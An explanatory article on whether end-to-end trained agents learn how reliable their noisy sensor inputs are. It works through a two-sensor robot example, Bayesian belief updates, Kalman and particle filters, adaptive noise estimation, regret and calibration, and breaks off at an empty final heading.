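# Can trained agents learn how reliable their inputs are?

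## What does it mean for a policy to estimate how reliable its inputs are?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations of its surroundings and chooses actions. Its observations are rarely exact. A distance sensor has random error, rain blurs a camera image, and a written report can be mistaken. An agent does better if it gives accurate inputs more weight than poor ones, and for decades engineers made this possible by measuring each sensor's error and writing the figure into the control software. Many agents are now neural networks that learn from results alone, without being given such a figure. Researchers in machine learning, robotics and neuroscience have all asked whether these networks still learn to estimate how reliable their inputs are, though they have not always meant the same thing by this.

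Suppose a small robot drives towards a wall and should stop as close as it can without touching it. Two sensors, A and B, each measure the distance in centimetres, and every reading contains some random error. This error, the difference between the true distance and the reading, is called observation noise.

### The policy and the hidden distance

The robot's policy is the rule that turns its observations into an action, here a wheel speed. In reinforcement learning, the designer chooses a reward rather than writing the policy directly. The reward might be a point for stopping near the wall and a heavy penalty for hitting it. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy over many attempts to increase the expected total reward. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that keeps an internal state, updates it with each new observation, and passes it to the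 policy, which picks the next action.

Training is end-to-end when it adjusts the whole network, from sensor readings to wheel speed, on the final objective. No part of the network then has a target of its own, such as the true noise of sensor B. The term also covers networks trained on correct answers instead of reward, as long as those answers give the distance and never the noise. Many such networks have no output for uncertainty. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues note in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the deep Q-network, a widely used design, outputs only the average future reward it predicts for each action. Any estimate of reliability would have to be represented inside the network or show in what the robot does.

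The robot never observes the distance itself, only readings of it. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It contains a hidden state (the distance), a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action, and an observation function, which gives the probability of each reading in each state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), the classic treatment in AI, uses the example of a robot in an office building where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. If that robot chooses each action from its latest observation alone, it does the same thing in every place that looks the same, so it needs memory. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) therefore defines a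 policy as a mapping from the whole history of observations and actions to the next action.

A long history is unwieldy, but a belief can stand in for it. The belief is the probability distribution over hidden states given everything the agent has observed and done so far. It is more than a best guess. The office robot might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, and in that condition, Kaelbling and colleagues argue, it may do better to look for a landmark than to act on the likelier floor. After an action $a$ and a new observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

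$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum moves the old belief forward using the transition function $T$. The wheels turned, so the wall should be about two centimetres nearer. The observation function $O$ then raises the probability of distances that would make the new reading likely and lowers the rest. The sensor's reliability determines the shape of $O$. It is a narrow peak for an accurate sensor, so one reading changes the belief a lot, but it is broad and flat for a noisy one, so the same reading hardly changes the belief.

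An agent with a correct belief needs nothing else from its history to act as well as possible. But updating the belief requires $T$ and $O$, which an end-to-end agent does not receive. Even with both, the exact calculation is in general "wildly intractable", in the words of *Reinforcement Learning*, so a trained network can at best approximate it.

### Noisy sensors, uncertain beliefs and missing knowledge

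Observation noise is a property of the sensor, and it can stay the same while the robot's uncertainty about the hidden state changes. Suppose sensor B has noise with a standard deviation of 3 cm, which is a variance of 9 cm². If the robot stands still and averages nine independent readings from B, the variance of the average is 1 cm². The robot is now much less uncertain about the distance, although the sensor is no more accurate. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, a review of how neuroscientists look for uncertainty in the brain, stress that uncertainty is a property of an observer's belief and so depends on the model of the world that the observer assumes. A robot that wrongly treats B as accurate will be too confident in an incorrect estimate of the distance.

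Uncertainty can also be classified by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or the sensors, and more training data would not remove it. Charpentier and colleagues give the example of a very noisy sensor. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, so more data could remove it. Their example is a state that the agent has never explored. If the robot trained only in front of plaster walls and now faces glass, its policy may act badly even when the readings are steady.

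*Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) counts measurement noise as aleatoric, but uncertainty about the size of that noise as epistemic, because a robot can reduce it by taking more measurements. Machine-learning researchers usually use "epistemic" more narrowly, according to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares their vocabulary with that of physicists. They mean uncertainty about a network's parameters after training, which more training data would reduce. The difference matters a lot for a robot that cannot tell which of its sensors got dirty overnight. No amount of extra training will identify the dirty sensor, but a few dozen readings from this morning might. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a type of POMDP that fits this case well, the contextual Markov decision process. Its hidden parameter, here the identity of the dirty sensor, stays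 fixed for one episode and can differ in the next.

Researchers have also criticized the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that researchers have used each term for several different mathematical quantities, and argues that a two-way split is too simple for what the field wants to measure. It proposes starting from the decision instead, and defining uncertainty as the loss an agent expects when it acts as well as its beliefs allow. If the loss is the squared error of an estimate, this uncertainty is the variance, which is also the natural measure for the robot.

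### The two sensors in numbers

Let the noise of sensor A have a standard deviation of 1 cm and that of sensor B 3 cm, with both correct on average and their errors independent. The robot combines the readings $x_A$ and $x_B$ into one estimate, $w x_A + (1-w) x_B$. For any weight $w$ the estimate is right on average, and its variance is

$$w^2 \sigma_A^2 + (1-w)^2 \sigma_B^2$$

This is smallest when each sensor's weight is proportional to one divided by its noise variance, a rule known as inverse-variance weighting. For unbiased Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, a sensor's reliability is this reciprocal. *Reliability-Based Weighting of Visual and Vestibular Cues in Displacement Estimation*, a study of how people combine sight with their sense of balance, derives the same rule from Bayes' theorem, assuming independent Gaussian noise and no prior preference for any value.

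The reliabilities are 1 for A and 1/9 for B, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The variance of the combined estimate is 0.81 × 1 + 0.01 × 9 = 0.9. Equal weights would give 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5, which is worse than using A alone, with a variance of 1. Adding B with the correct weight reduces the variance by only a tenth compared with using A alone. The larger benefit of knowing the reliabilities in this example is avoiding the increase in variance from giving B too much weight.

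If the sensors swap quality because dust settles on A and a technician cleans B, but the policy keeps its weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the variance rises to 0.81 × 9 + 0.01 × 1 = 7.3.

| Weights on A and B | Variance, A good and B poor | Variance after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1, fixed | 0.9 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 and 0.5, fixed | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Follow the current reliabilities | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If each arrangement holds on half of all days, fixed weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an average squared error of 4.1. Equal weights are the best fixed choice, with an error of 2.5, and training on such a mixture of days would push a network towards them if it had no access to the current reliabilities. Reaching an error of 0.9 every day requires weights that change with the reliabilities.

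### Three abilities that produce the same weights

If the robot faces a wall on a day when sensor A is good, a policy that gives A a weight of 0.9 appears to estimate its sensors' reliability well. At least three different abilities could produce that weight.

It could be a fixed weighting. If A was the better sensor throughout training, wheel speeds based mostly on A earned more reward, so the training algorithm set the network's parameters to favor A, and they stay that way afterward. This weighting could be called an accurate estimate of reliability, but the training algorithm made it once, from the training data. While the robot drives, the network does not respond to the current quality of either sensor, and on the day of the swap the error grows to 7.3.

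The policy could instead be reading a visible reliability cue, a sign in the current input that shows how noisy it is. Suppose B measures distance from a camera image, and the image loses contrast whenever the measurement is poor. A network can learn a function that turns contrast into a weight. The function is fixed after training, but it computes a new weight for each image and needs no memory. People do something similar. In *Learning new perceptual skills*, a study of depth perception, participants gave less weight to binocular disparity (the difference between the two eyes' images) as soon as the experimenters made that signal noisier, even when the other signal was a sound they had only just learned to use for judging depth.

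Often there is no such sign. A reading of 41.2 cm looks the same from a clean sensor as from a dirty one, so the policy would have to infer a hidden noise level from a history of observations. Even a long record of disagreements between the sensors is not enough on its own to identify the poor one, because the difference between their readings has a variance of 1 + 9 = 10 whichever it is. The robot has to compare each sensor with something else it can predict. While it stands still, the good sensor's readings scatter by about 1 cm and the poor one's by about 3 cm. Twenty readings are enough to estimate each spread to within roughly 16%, which easily tells the two apart. While it moves, it can compare each reading with where its own wheel movements should have put it. The Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noise, is based on this comparison. Feedback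 on past errors can also help. Participants in *Trust in haptic assistance* aimed at targets using a visual cue and a force on the hand, and nine of the ten weighted the visual cue significantly differently when its reliability changed.

Reading a visible cue and inferring a hidden noise level are both ways of estimating reliability while acting, because the network computes the weight it gives an input from its current or earlier observations in the episode. Different sensor quality leads to different observations and therefore a different weight, whereas a fixed weighting stays the same.

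### Telling the abilities apart

The most direct test is to freeze the trained policy, change the noise and measure the error. Even an ideal agent's error rises when its sensors get worse, so the policy's error has to be compared with that of the best fixed weighting over the same range of conditions. In the example, the best fixed weighting has an error of 2.5 if the two arrangements are equally common. *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback* (Orhan and Ma, 2016) includes a check of this type, comparing its networks with reference models that weight every input equally.

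The speed of the change also helps distinguish these policies. A policy that reads a visible cue can adjust on the first altered observation, while one that infers a hidden noise level needs time to collect evidence, and a fixed weighting doesn't change. The two studies of people fit this pattern. Disparity lost weight instantly, while *Trust in haptic assistance* measured the weights only over the last 100 trials of each block, to give participants time to calibrate.

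Error figures still give the weights only indirectly, but an experimenter can measure the weights by making the inputs conflict. If the robot receives 40 cm from A and 44 cm from B and behaves as though the wall were 40.4 cm away, the weight on A is 0.9; if it behaves as though the wall were 42 cm away, the weight is 0.5. A robot that keeps a safety margin to avoid collisions will not stop at its estimate of the distance, so the experimenter has to find which distance, when reported by both sensors, produces the same action. The conflict should be small, or the robot may treat one sensor as broken. A single test cannot separate the three abilities, because all of them can give a weight of 0.9 on a day when A is good, so the experimenter has to repeat it after the noise has changed. On the day of the swap, a policy that follows the reliabilities should behave as though the wall were 43.6 cm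 away, while one with fixed weights will still act on 40.4 cm.

A policy can also respond to reliability while keeping the weights on its sensors constant, for example by driving more slowly when both sensors are poor. To find out what the network represents, researchers use probes, small models trained to read a quantity out of another network's internal activity. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains that the probe is usually a linear function because a more powerful one might compute the quantity itself. Lambrechts and colleagues used a related measure, the amount of information that a network's memory shares with the correct belief.

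A probe can succeed even if the network does not represent reliability. If activity in the robot's network rises whenever the camera image loses contrast, it may represent the reliability of sensor B, or just the contrast. Walker and colleagues collect four criteria that neuroscientists apply to this problem, and they transfer well to artificial networks. The activity should change with uncertainty (sensitivity), and still do so when contrast stays constant and the uncertainty changes for another reason (specificity). It should not change with features unrelated to uncertainty (invariance). It should also affect behaviour (functionality), which a probe alone cannot establish because a network can carry information that its policy never uses.

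The strongest evidence for that last criterion comes from intervening on the internal activity. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this for plans rather than reliability, in an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. The paper trained probes to find where the agent represents its future route and the routes of the boxes, then altered that activity to force a chosen route. Interventions in the network's third layer succeeded in 98.8% of attempts for the agent's route and 80.6% for the boxes' routes. The equivalent experiment on the robot would leave both readings unchanged, push the activity towards the pattern that represents "B is noisy", and check whether the robot then gives A more weight in the conflict test. It would also need the paper's control, which replaced the trained probes with randomly initialised ones. With those probes, third-layer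 interventions on the agent's route still succeeded 27.8% of the time.

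## What would an ideal Bayesian agent do with inputs of unknown reliability?

To judge how well a trained policy weighs its inputs, a researcher needs to know the best any agent could do with the same observations. The usual reference is an ideal Bayesian agent, which has a correct probability model of its world and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward under its belief. Nobody can compute its behaviour for most realistic tasks, but the calculation takes only a few lines for one drifting quantity and one noisy sensor.

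### The Kalman filter for a drifting distance

Suppose the robot stands still and measures its distance to a trolley that someone keeps nudging back and forth. Between readings the true distance $x$ changes by a random amount with variance $q$, the process variance. The sensor then reports the distance plus noise with variance $r$:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + v_t$$

Both random terms are Gaussian and independent, with mean zero, so the distance follows a random walk. The agent's belief about the distance is then also Gaussian, so the estimate $\hat{x}$ and its error variance $P$ describe it completely.

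At each step the agent first predicts. A random walk is as likely to go up as down, so the estimate stays where it was, but the trolley may have moved, and the variance grows to $M = P + q$. When the new reading arrives, the agent has two independent pieces of evidence, a prediction with variance $M$ and a reading with variance $r$. This is the two-sensor problem again with the prediction in place of one sensor, and inverse-variance weighting solves it. The weight on the reading is the Kalman gain, $K$:

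$$K = \frac{M}{M+r}, \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x} + K\,(y - \hat{x}), \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-K)M = Kr$$

The term in brackets is the innovation, the difference between the reading and its prediction. Rudolf Kálmán published the filter in 1960, but correcting an estimate by a fraction of the innovation is a much older idea. In *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics*, Mohan, Naik and colleagues (2015) describe Indian astronomers who revised their planetary parameters this way from about AD 500, and suggest that the astronomers chose the fraction by judgement.

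If $q$ and $r$ stay constant, the gain settles at a steady value. Putting $P = Mr/(M+r)$ into $M = P + q$ gives $M^2 - qM - qr = 0$, and therefore

$$M = \frac{q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4qr}}{2}$$

Suppose $q$ is 1 cm². With a good sensor, $r = 2$, the prediction variance $M$ is 2, the gain $K$ is 0.5 and the error variance is 1. With a poor sensor, $r = 20$, the prediction variance is 5, the gain is 0.2 and the error variance is 4. The filter gives each reading from the poor sensor less weight and compensates by averaging over more past readings. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) shows that such a steady filter is equivalent to exponential smoothing with a time constant of $-1/\ln(1-K)$ steps, which is 1.4 steps for the good sensor and 4.5 for the poor one.

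The gain takes a while to settle. An agent that starts out knowing nothing about the distance has to adopt the first reading as its estimate, so its first gain is 1 however poor the sensor is. For $r = 20$, the next three gains are 0.51, 0.36 and 0.29. According to *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025), the gain settles most slowly when $q$ is tiny, so in short episodes a constant weight can differ noticeably from the ideal one even though the noise never changes.

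These gains don't depend on the readings, so an engineer who knows $q$ and $r$ can compute them all before switching the sensor on. A network trained with constant noise could therefore match the ideal filter after the first few steps by using a single fixed weighting.

### The cost of an outdated gain

Now let dust settle on the sensor, so that $r$ rises from 2 to 20, while the filter keeps its gain of 0.5. The error after an update consists of a share $1-K$ of the prediction error and a share $K$ of the sensor noise. Its variance in the long run therefore satisfies

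$$P = (1-K)^2(P+q) + K^2 r$$

With $K = 0.5$, $q = 1$ and $r = 20$, this gives $P = 7$, while the correct gain of 0.2 would give 4. The dust therefore raises the error variance from 1 to 4 even with the best gain, and trusting the sensor too much adds another 3. The filter's formula for its error variance still gives 1 because it uses the old value of $r$.

### How innovations reveal the noise level

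The filter can observe its innovations, the differences between its readings and predictions, but not its error. The variance of the innovations is the prediction variance plus the sensor variance. At a gain of 0.5, this is 2 + 2 = 4 with the clean sensor and 8 + 20 = 28 with the dusty one. An innovation of 8 cm is therefore four standard deviations from zero with the clean sensor but only about 1.5 with the dusty one, so a few readings are enough to show that something has changed.

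They do not show what has changed. If the sensor stays clean but someone starts pushing the trolley harder, so that $q$ rises from 1 to 10, the innovation variance also rises, to 16. At $q = 19$, the innovation variance is 28 and the error variance is 7, both the same as with the dusty sensor. But the gain should be lowered if the sensor is dusty and raised if the trolley is being pushed harder.

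The order of the innovations can show whether the sensor is noisier than the filter assumes or the trolley moves more than it assumes. If the sensor is noisier, the estimate moves too far towards each random error. A reading that is 10 cm too high raises the estimate by about 5 cm, and the next reading will probably fall below it, so successive innovations tend to have opposite signs. If the trolley moves more, the estimate lags. A 10 cm move produces a correction of only 5 cm, so the next innovation has the same sign.

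*On the Identification of Noise Covariances and Adaptive Kalman Filtering* (Zhang, Sidoti and colleagues, 2020) gives a general formula for this covariance. For the random walk, it reduces to $C_1 = M - K C_0$, where $C_0$ is the variance of the innovations and $C_1$ is the covariance between consecutive innovations.

| $q$ | $r$ | Error variance at gain 0.5 | Innovation variance | Covariance of successive innovations | Correct gain |
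|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 7 | 28 | −6 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 16 | +6 | 0.85 |
| 19 | 2 | 7 | 28 | +12 | 0.91 |

The agent can recover both variances from two averages over past innovations. With the dusty sensor, $M = C_1 + K C_0 = -6 + 14 = 8$, so $r = 28 - 8 = 20$, and since the error variance at this gain is 7, $q = 8 - 7 = 1$. But the covariance takes longer to measure than the variance. The agent needs about 90 readings to distinguish a correlation of −6/28, about −0.2, from chance. So for a while, even a careful agent may be sure that its predictions have got worse but unable to tell whether the sensor or the trolley has changed.

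At the correct gain, successive innovations are uncorrelated, which is why the first row shows a zero. Mehra (1970), in *On the identification of variances and adaptive Kalman filtering*, proposed using this fact to test whether a filter is working optimally. A simpler approach, covariance matching, compares only the size of the innovations with its theoretical value. Zhang and colleagues describe a version that raises the assumed process noise $q$ whenever the innovations are too large, and note that nobody has proved that it converges. With a dusty sensor, raising $q$ increases the gain when it should be reduced.

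Any agent can learn only so much from innovations. Zhang and colleagues prove a condition for when the noise variances of a linear system can be identified, by counting the independent equations that the innovations provide. One of their examples has three hidden quantities and two sensors, which gives nine unknown variances and covariances but only eight independent equations, so no amount of data can determine them all. In their setting, the sensor noise can always be identified, and only the process noise can remain ambiguous.

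The test also assumes that the random pushes are independent. If someone pushes the trolley the same way for several seconds, the innovations will be correlated even when $q$ and $r$ are correct on average. *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics* (2026) proves that, with independent sensor noise, the innovations are uncorrelated only if the process noise is too. It uses the leftover correlation to learn the pattern of the pushes. A constant sensor offset is worse, because if the sensor always reads 5 cm too high, the estimate is also 5 cm too high and the innovations look normal.

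### A belief about the noise itself

The calculation above gives a single value for $r$ but doesn't show how sure the agent should be of it. A Bayesian agent treats $r$ as another hidden quantity and keeps a joint belief over the distance and the noise.

Suppose the robot knows that its sensor is either clean ($r = 2$) or dusty ($r = 20$) today, with equal probability. It can run two Kalman filters side by side, one for each possibility. Suppose both have settled and predict 40 cm, and the next reading is 46 cm. Under the clean-sensor filter, innovations have variance 4, so an innovation of 6 has a probability density of 0.0022. Under the dusty-sensor filter, the variance is 25 and the density is 0.039. The ratio is about 17.5, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the sensor is dusty rises from 50% to 95%. A small innovation is much weaker evidence that the sensor is clean. A reading of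 41 cm, for example, would have favoured a clean sensor by a ratio of only 2.3, lowering the probability of dust from 50% to 31%.

The agent's best estimate is the average of the two filters' estimates, weighted by their new probabilities. After the reading of 46, it moves by 1.3 cm, which gives the reading an effective weight of 0.22. A reading of 41 would have had a weight of 0.41. When the reliability is unknown, then, the ideal weight depends on the reading, and outlying readings count for less. No single linear filter does this, however well its gain is tuned.

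When reliability can take more than two values, the agent can use a grid of candidates. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2013 method by Matisko and Havlena that generates many candidate pairs of process and sensor covariances, runs a Kalman filter for each pair, and computes each pair's posterior probability. The computation required grows quickly with the number of unknowns, which is Zhang and colleagues' main objection to Bayesian methods in general.

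Särkkä and Hartikainen (2013), in *Variational Bayesian Adaptation of Noise Covariances in Non-Linear Kalman Filtering*, replace the grid with an approximation. The exact joint belief is intractable, so they treat it as the product of a Gaussian belief about the state and an inverse-Wishart distribution, a standard choice for unknown variances, over the noise. The two parts depend on each other, so the algorithm alternates between them a few times for each reading. It updates the state estimate as if the current estimate of $r$ were correct, then updates the estimate of $r$ from what is left over. For one sensor, the second step amounts to a running average of

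$$(y - \hat{x}_{\text{new}})^2 + P_{\text{new}}$$

We need to add $P$ because the estimate has already moved towards the reading, which makes the leftover difference too small. With the dusty sensor and the correct gain, these differences have a variance of 16, and adding the error variance of 4 gives the true variance of 20.

To allow for noise that changes over time, the algorithm discounts old evidence by a factor $\rho$ before each step. In the main example $\rho$ was about 0.95, which gives a memory of roughly 20 readings. A longer memory makes the noise estimates smoother but slower to adjust when the noise changes, and no setting of $\rho$ avoids this trade-off.

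Särkkä and Hartikainen tested the method on a simulated target moving through areas where the sensors' errors became larger and correlated. In a typical run, a filter that received the true noise covariance at every step tracked the target best. The adaptive filters came next, and filters with a fixed covariance were clearly the worst, even though the comparison included a wide range of fixed values. One would expect this order, because a filter that has to learn the noise from data gets only part of the benefit of knowing it.

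### Particle filters

The Kalman filter needs a belief that stays Gaussian, but the office robot's belief has two separate peaks, at the fourth and seventh floors. Its average is somewhere around the fifth floor, where the robot certainly isn't. *A Tutorial on Particle Filtering and Smoothing* (Doucet and Johansen, 2008) explains that non-linear, non-Gaussian models usually have no analytic solution, and that particle filters have been a popular way to solve them numerically since 1993.

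A particle filter represents the belief as a large number of guesses, called particles. For the trolley, each particle could hold a distance and a value of $r$. The filter moves every particle at random according to the motion model, then weights each by how probable the new reading would be if that particle were correct. If the reading is 46 cm, a particle at 40 cm with $r = 20$ gets about a thousand times the weight of one at 40 cm with $r = 2$. The filter then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, which tends to copy good guesses and drop bad ones. *Particle Filter Made Simple* (2025) calls the method "Bayes' rule in sampled form", and with enough particles it approximates the exact belief.

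The same weighting causes the main difficulty, degeneracy, in which a few particles end up with nearly all the weight. This is a particular problem when $r$ is unknown but constant. The trolley moves, so the distances spread out again at each step, but the values of $r$ are only ever copied or lost. *Sequential Monte Carlo Smoothing with Parameter Estimation* (2016) reviews two remedies. One redraws the parameter values near the existing ones at each step. The other keeps a short summary of the evidence about the parameter for each particle, and the filter can draw new values from that summary.

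*Efficient Online Inference and Learning in Partially Known Nonlinear State-Space Models* (2024) uses a summary of this type for sensor noise. Each particle has its own inverse-Wishart distribution over the noise, and each observation adds one to its evidence count. The particle then predicts the next reading with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so one bad reading eliminates fewer particles. Random sampling errors still accumulate over time, as *Particle Learning and Smoothing* (2010) acknowledges about its own method. Particle methods also often perform poorly in high dimensions, according to *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024). They can supply a near-exact benchmark for a task with a few hidden quantities, but hardly for a policy that drives from raw camera images.

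### Excess error, regret and calibration

Excess error is the policy's mean squared error minus the ideal agent's under the same conditions. The filter with the outdated gain has an excess error of 3 when $r = 20$ and 0 when $r = 2$.

A small excess error doesn't show that a policy tracks its sensor's reliability, because a policy that ignores reliability can also score close to the ideal. Suppose clean and dusty days are equally common, and each lasts long enough for the filter to settle. A filter that receives the true $r$ each day has an average error of 2.5. The best fixed gain for this mixture is 0.26, and its average error is 2.85, only 14% higher. Researchers therefore need to choose noise levels at which the best fixed weighting does clearly worse than the ideal.

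The choice of ideal also matters. A filter that receives the true $r$ has information that the policy lacks, and even a perfect Bayesian agent performs worse than this filter while it is still learning $r$. The filter is easy to compute, though, and a policy that comes close to its performance has done well. If the policy does not come close, the fair comparison is with an agent that has to infer $r$ from the same readings.

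Regret measures the loss in reward instead of accuracy. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, who build Kalman filter layers into policies, define the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected discounted reward from the starting state. The regret of any other policy $\pi$ is the difference:

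$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward and $\pi^*$ is the best policy that uses only the history of observations and actions. How much an estimation error reduces the reward depends on the task. Suppose the robot earns a point whenever its estimate is within 2 cm of the truth. With a dusty sensor, it earns the point 68% of the time using the correct gain and 55% using the outdated gain. If 10 cm is close enough, it earns the point almost every time with either gain, so the regret is practically zero despite the excess error of 3.

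Regret also depends on how the agent uses its estimate. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State-Action Gaussian-POMDPs* (McAllister and Rasmussen, 2017) extended a learning method that chose actions directly from noisy observations. A controller that reacts strongly to small deviations amplifies this noise and feeds it back into the motion. McAllister and Rasmussen had the policy act on the mean of a filtered belief instead, and they simulated the filter while optimizing the policy. When the task was to swing up a pole on a cart, this worked better than adding the same kind of filter to a policy trained without one. An ideal agent may also act to learn how good its sensor is, for instance by pausing for a few extra readings when knowing this would affect its next move.

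Calibration compares an agent's stated uncertainty with its actual errors. If the agent gives 95% intervals, about 95% of them should contain the true value. The filter with the outdated gain calculates an error variance of 1, which gives a 95% interval of about ±2 cm. The true error variance is 7, so that interval contains the distance only 54% of the time. Covariance matching can detect this overconfidence without the true distance, because the innovations have a variance of 28 where the filter predicts 4.

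A calibrated filter can still make poor estimates. The same filter would be calibrated on dusty days if it kept its poor gain but reported a variance of 7. A filter can also be calibrated on average without tracking reliability. With the fixed gain of 0.26, an interval of ±3.4 cm contains the truth 95% of the time overall, but 99% of the time on clean days and 90% on dusty ones. So calibration has to hold at each noise level. If a policy outputs only actions, researchers have to obtain an interval from probes or behavioural tests before they can check its calibration.

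### When the ideal is not a fair standard

The Kalman filter is the best linear filter for a known model, and the best of any kind if the noise is Gaussian, as *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (2026) states. Outside those conditions, it can be less accurate than its reputation suggests. Greenberg, Yannay and Mannor (2023) found this in *Optimization or Architecture* while tracking simulated targets by radar. Their neural network, which combined a Kalman filter with a recurrent memory, was clearly more accurate than a standard Kalman filter whose noise variances they had estimated from data. But when they trained the standard filter's noise parameters to minimize the tracking error, as they had trained the network, the filter beat the network. They list ten earlier studies that compared an optimized non-linear model with a Kalman filter that nobody had optimized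 in the same way.

The reason is that the radar problem breaks the filter's assumptions in ways that are easy to miss. The targets turn, and noise that is independent in distance and angle stops being independent when converted to ordinary coordinates. An earlier version, *The Fragility of Noise Estimation in Kalman Filter* (Greenberg, Mannor and Yannay, 2021), reports that the tuned parameters did better even than the true noise covariances. In a filter with the wrong model, the best value of $r$ also has to compensate for errors elsewhere in the model. A network can therefore beat a Kalman filter without beating the ideal, and weights that differ from those the true noise implies may still be right.

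The ideal agent's estimate also depends on its prior. In the two-filter example, a reading of 46 raised the probability of dust from 50% to 95%. If only one day in ten is dusty, the same reading raises it from 10% to 66%, so the agent keeps more trust in the sensor. A network trained on that mix of days should do the same. It would seem slow to respond to dust when compared with a filter that has a 50% prior, even though its response is correct for its training conditions. A fair comparison uses a filter whose prior matches the mix of noise levels in the policy's training.

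That rule fails when the noise in deployment falls outside the range that occurred in training. A Bayesian agent whose prior gives $r = 20$ a probability of zero will never infer it, however many wild readings it receives. An agent whose prior includes $r = 20$ will, but only because somebody put that possibility into its model. Comparing a trained network with the second agent therefore mixes how well the network infers reliability from its observations with whether its training gave it any reason to consider such noise.

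## When does earning reward require a policy to track reliability?

A filter that accounts for how noisy its sensor is makes better estimates than one that doesn't. But end-to-end training rewards actions, and a better estimate doesn't always change which action is best. Whether tracking reliability increases reward therefore depends on the task.

### Sufficient but not necessary

According to the classical theory, an agent can act optimally on its belief alone. *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (2026) explains that two histories that produce the same belief give the same probabilities for future states, observations and costs under any sequence of actions, so no other detail of the past can improve the next choice. A hidden noise level is part of the hidden state, so an agent that computed the full belief would automatically track reliability.

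But a good agent doesn't always have to compute the belief. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points out that results like those of Kaelbling and colleagues show how to build an optimal controller from beliefs, but leave open whether a controller without them could do equally well. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024), a tutorial, uses the term "information state" for any summary of the history that is enough to evaluate performance and to predict its own next value. The belief is one such summary, but some problems have simpler ones.

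*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) ranks summaries by how much they preserve. The most detailed kind keeps the rewards and the dynamics, a coarser kind keeps only the value of each action, and the coarsest keeps only the action the policy selects. A network that learns action values end-to-end can learn the middle kind as a by-product, as *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) explains. A belief must also predict the next observation, but training on reward alone favors keeping that extra detail only when it affects what the agent earns.

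### Constant noise and quadratic costs

Constant noise is the simplest case in which a policy needs no running estimate of reliability. Once the filter has settled, the optimal weighting and the error variance are both constant, so a safety margin that depends on that variance can be constant too. Training can therefore set the weighting and the margin once.

Another well-known case is linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, in which the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian, and the cost is a sum of squares. Suppose the robot now tries to keep a set distance from the trolley. Let $x$ be its deviation from that distance and $u$ its own movement, so that $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t$, and let each step cost $x^2 + u^2$. If the robot could observe $x$ exactly, the expected future cost would be $s x^2$ plus a constant, where $s$ satisfies

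$$s = 1 + s - \frac{s^2}{s+1}$$

This gives $s^2 = s + 1$, so $s$ is 1.618 and the best movement is $u = -0.618\,x$. When the robot has only noisy readings, the best movement is $-0.618\,\hat{x}$, where $\hat{x}$ is the mean of its belief about the true deviation. The factor 0.618 does not depend on the process variance $q$ or the sensor variance $r$. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) describes this property, which is called certainty equivalence. The agent acts as if its current estimate were correct, and in this problem doing so is optimal.

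Such a robot cannot ignore reliability, because its estimate $\hat{x}$ comes from a filter whose gain depends on $r$. Its average cost per step is $1.618\,q + P$, where $P$ is the variance of the estimation error. With $q = 1$, the cost is 2.6 when the sensor is clean. When dust settles on the sensor, the cost rises to 5.6 with the correct gain and 8.6 with the gain set for the clean sensor. A policy that must handle both conditions therefore needs to adjust its gain, even though the rule that turns its estimate into a movement never changes.

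Even if the robot doesn't know $r$, it can still act on the mean alone, provided that its movements don't affect the sensor's quality. It knows how far it moved and can subtract that from the readings, so no movement reveals more than another. This follows from Bar-Shalom and Tse's classical theorem that certainty equivalence holds in a linear problem with quadratic costs if the agent's actions cannot affect how uncertain it will be. They also argued the converse, but Derpich and Yüksel later found an error in that part of the proof and gave a counterexample.

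### Actions that depend on uncertainty

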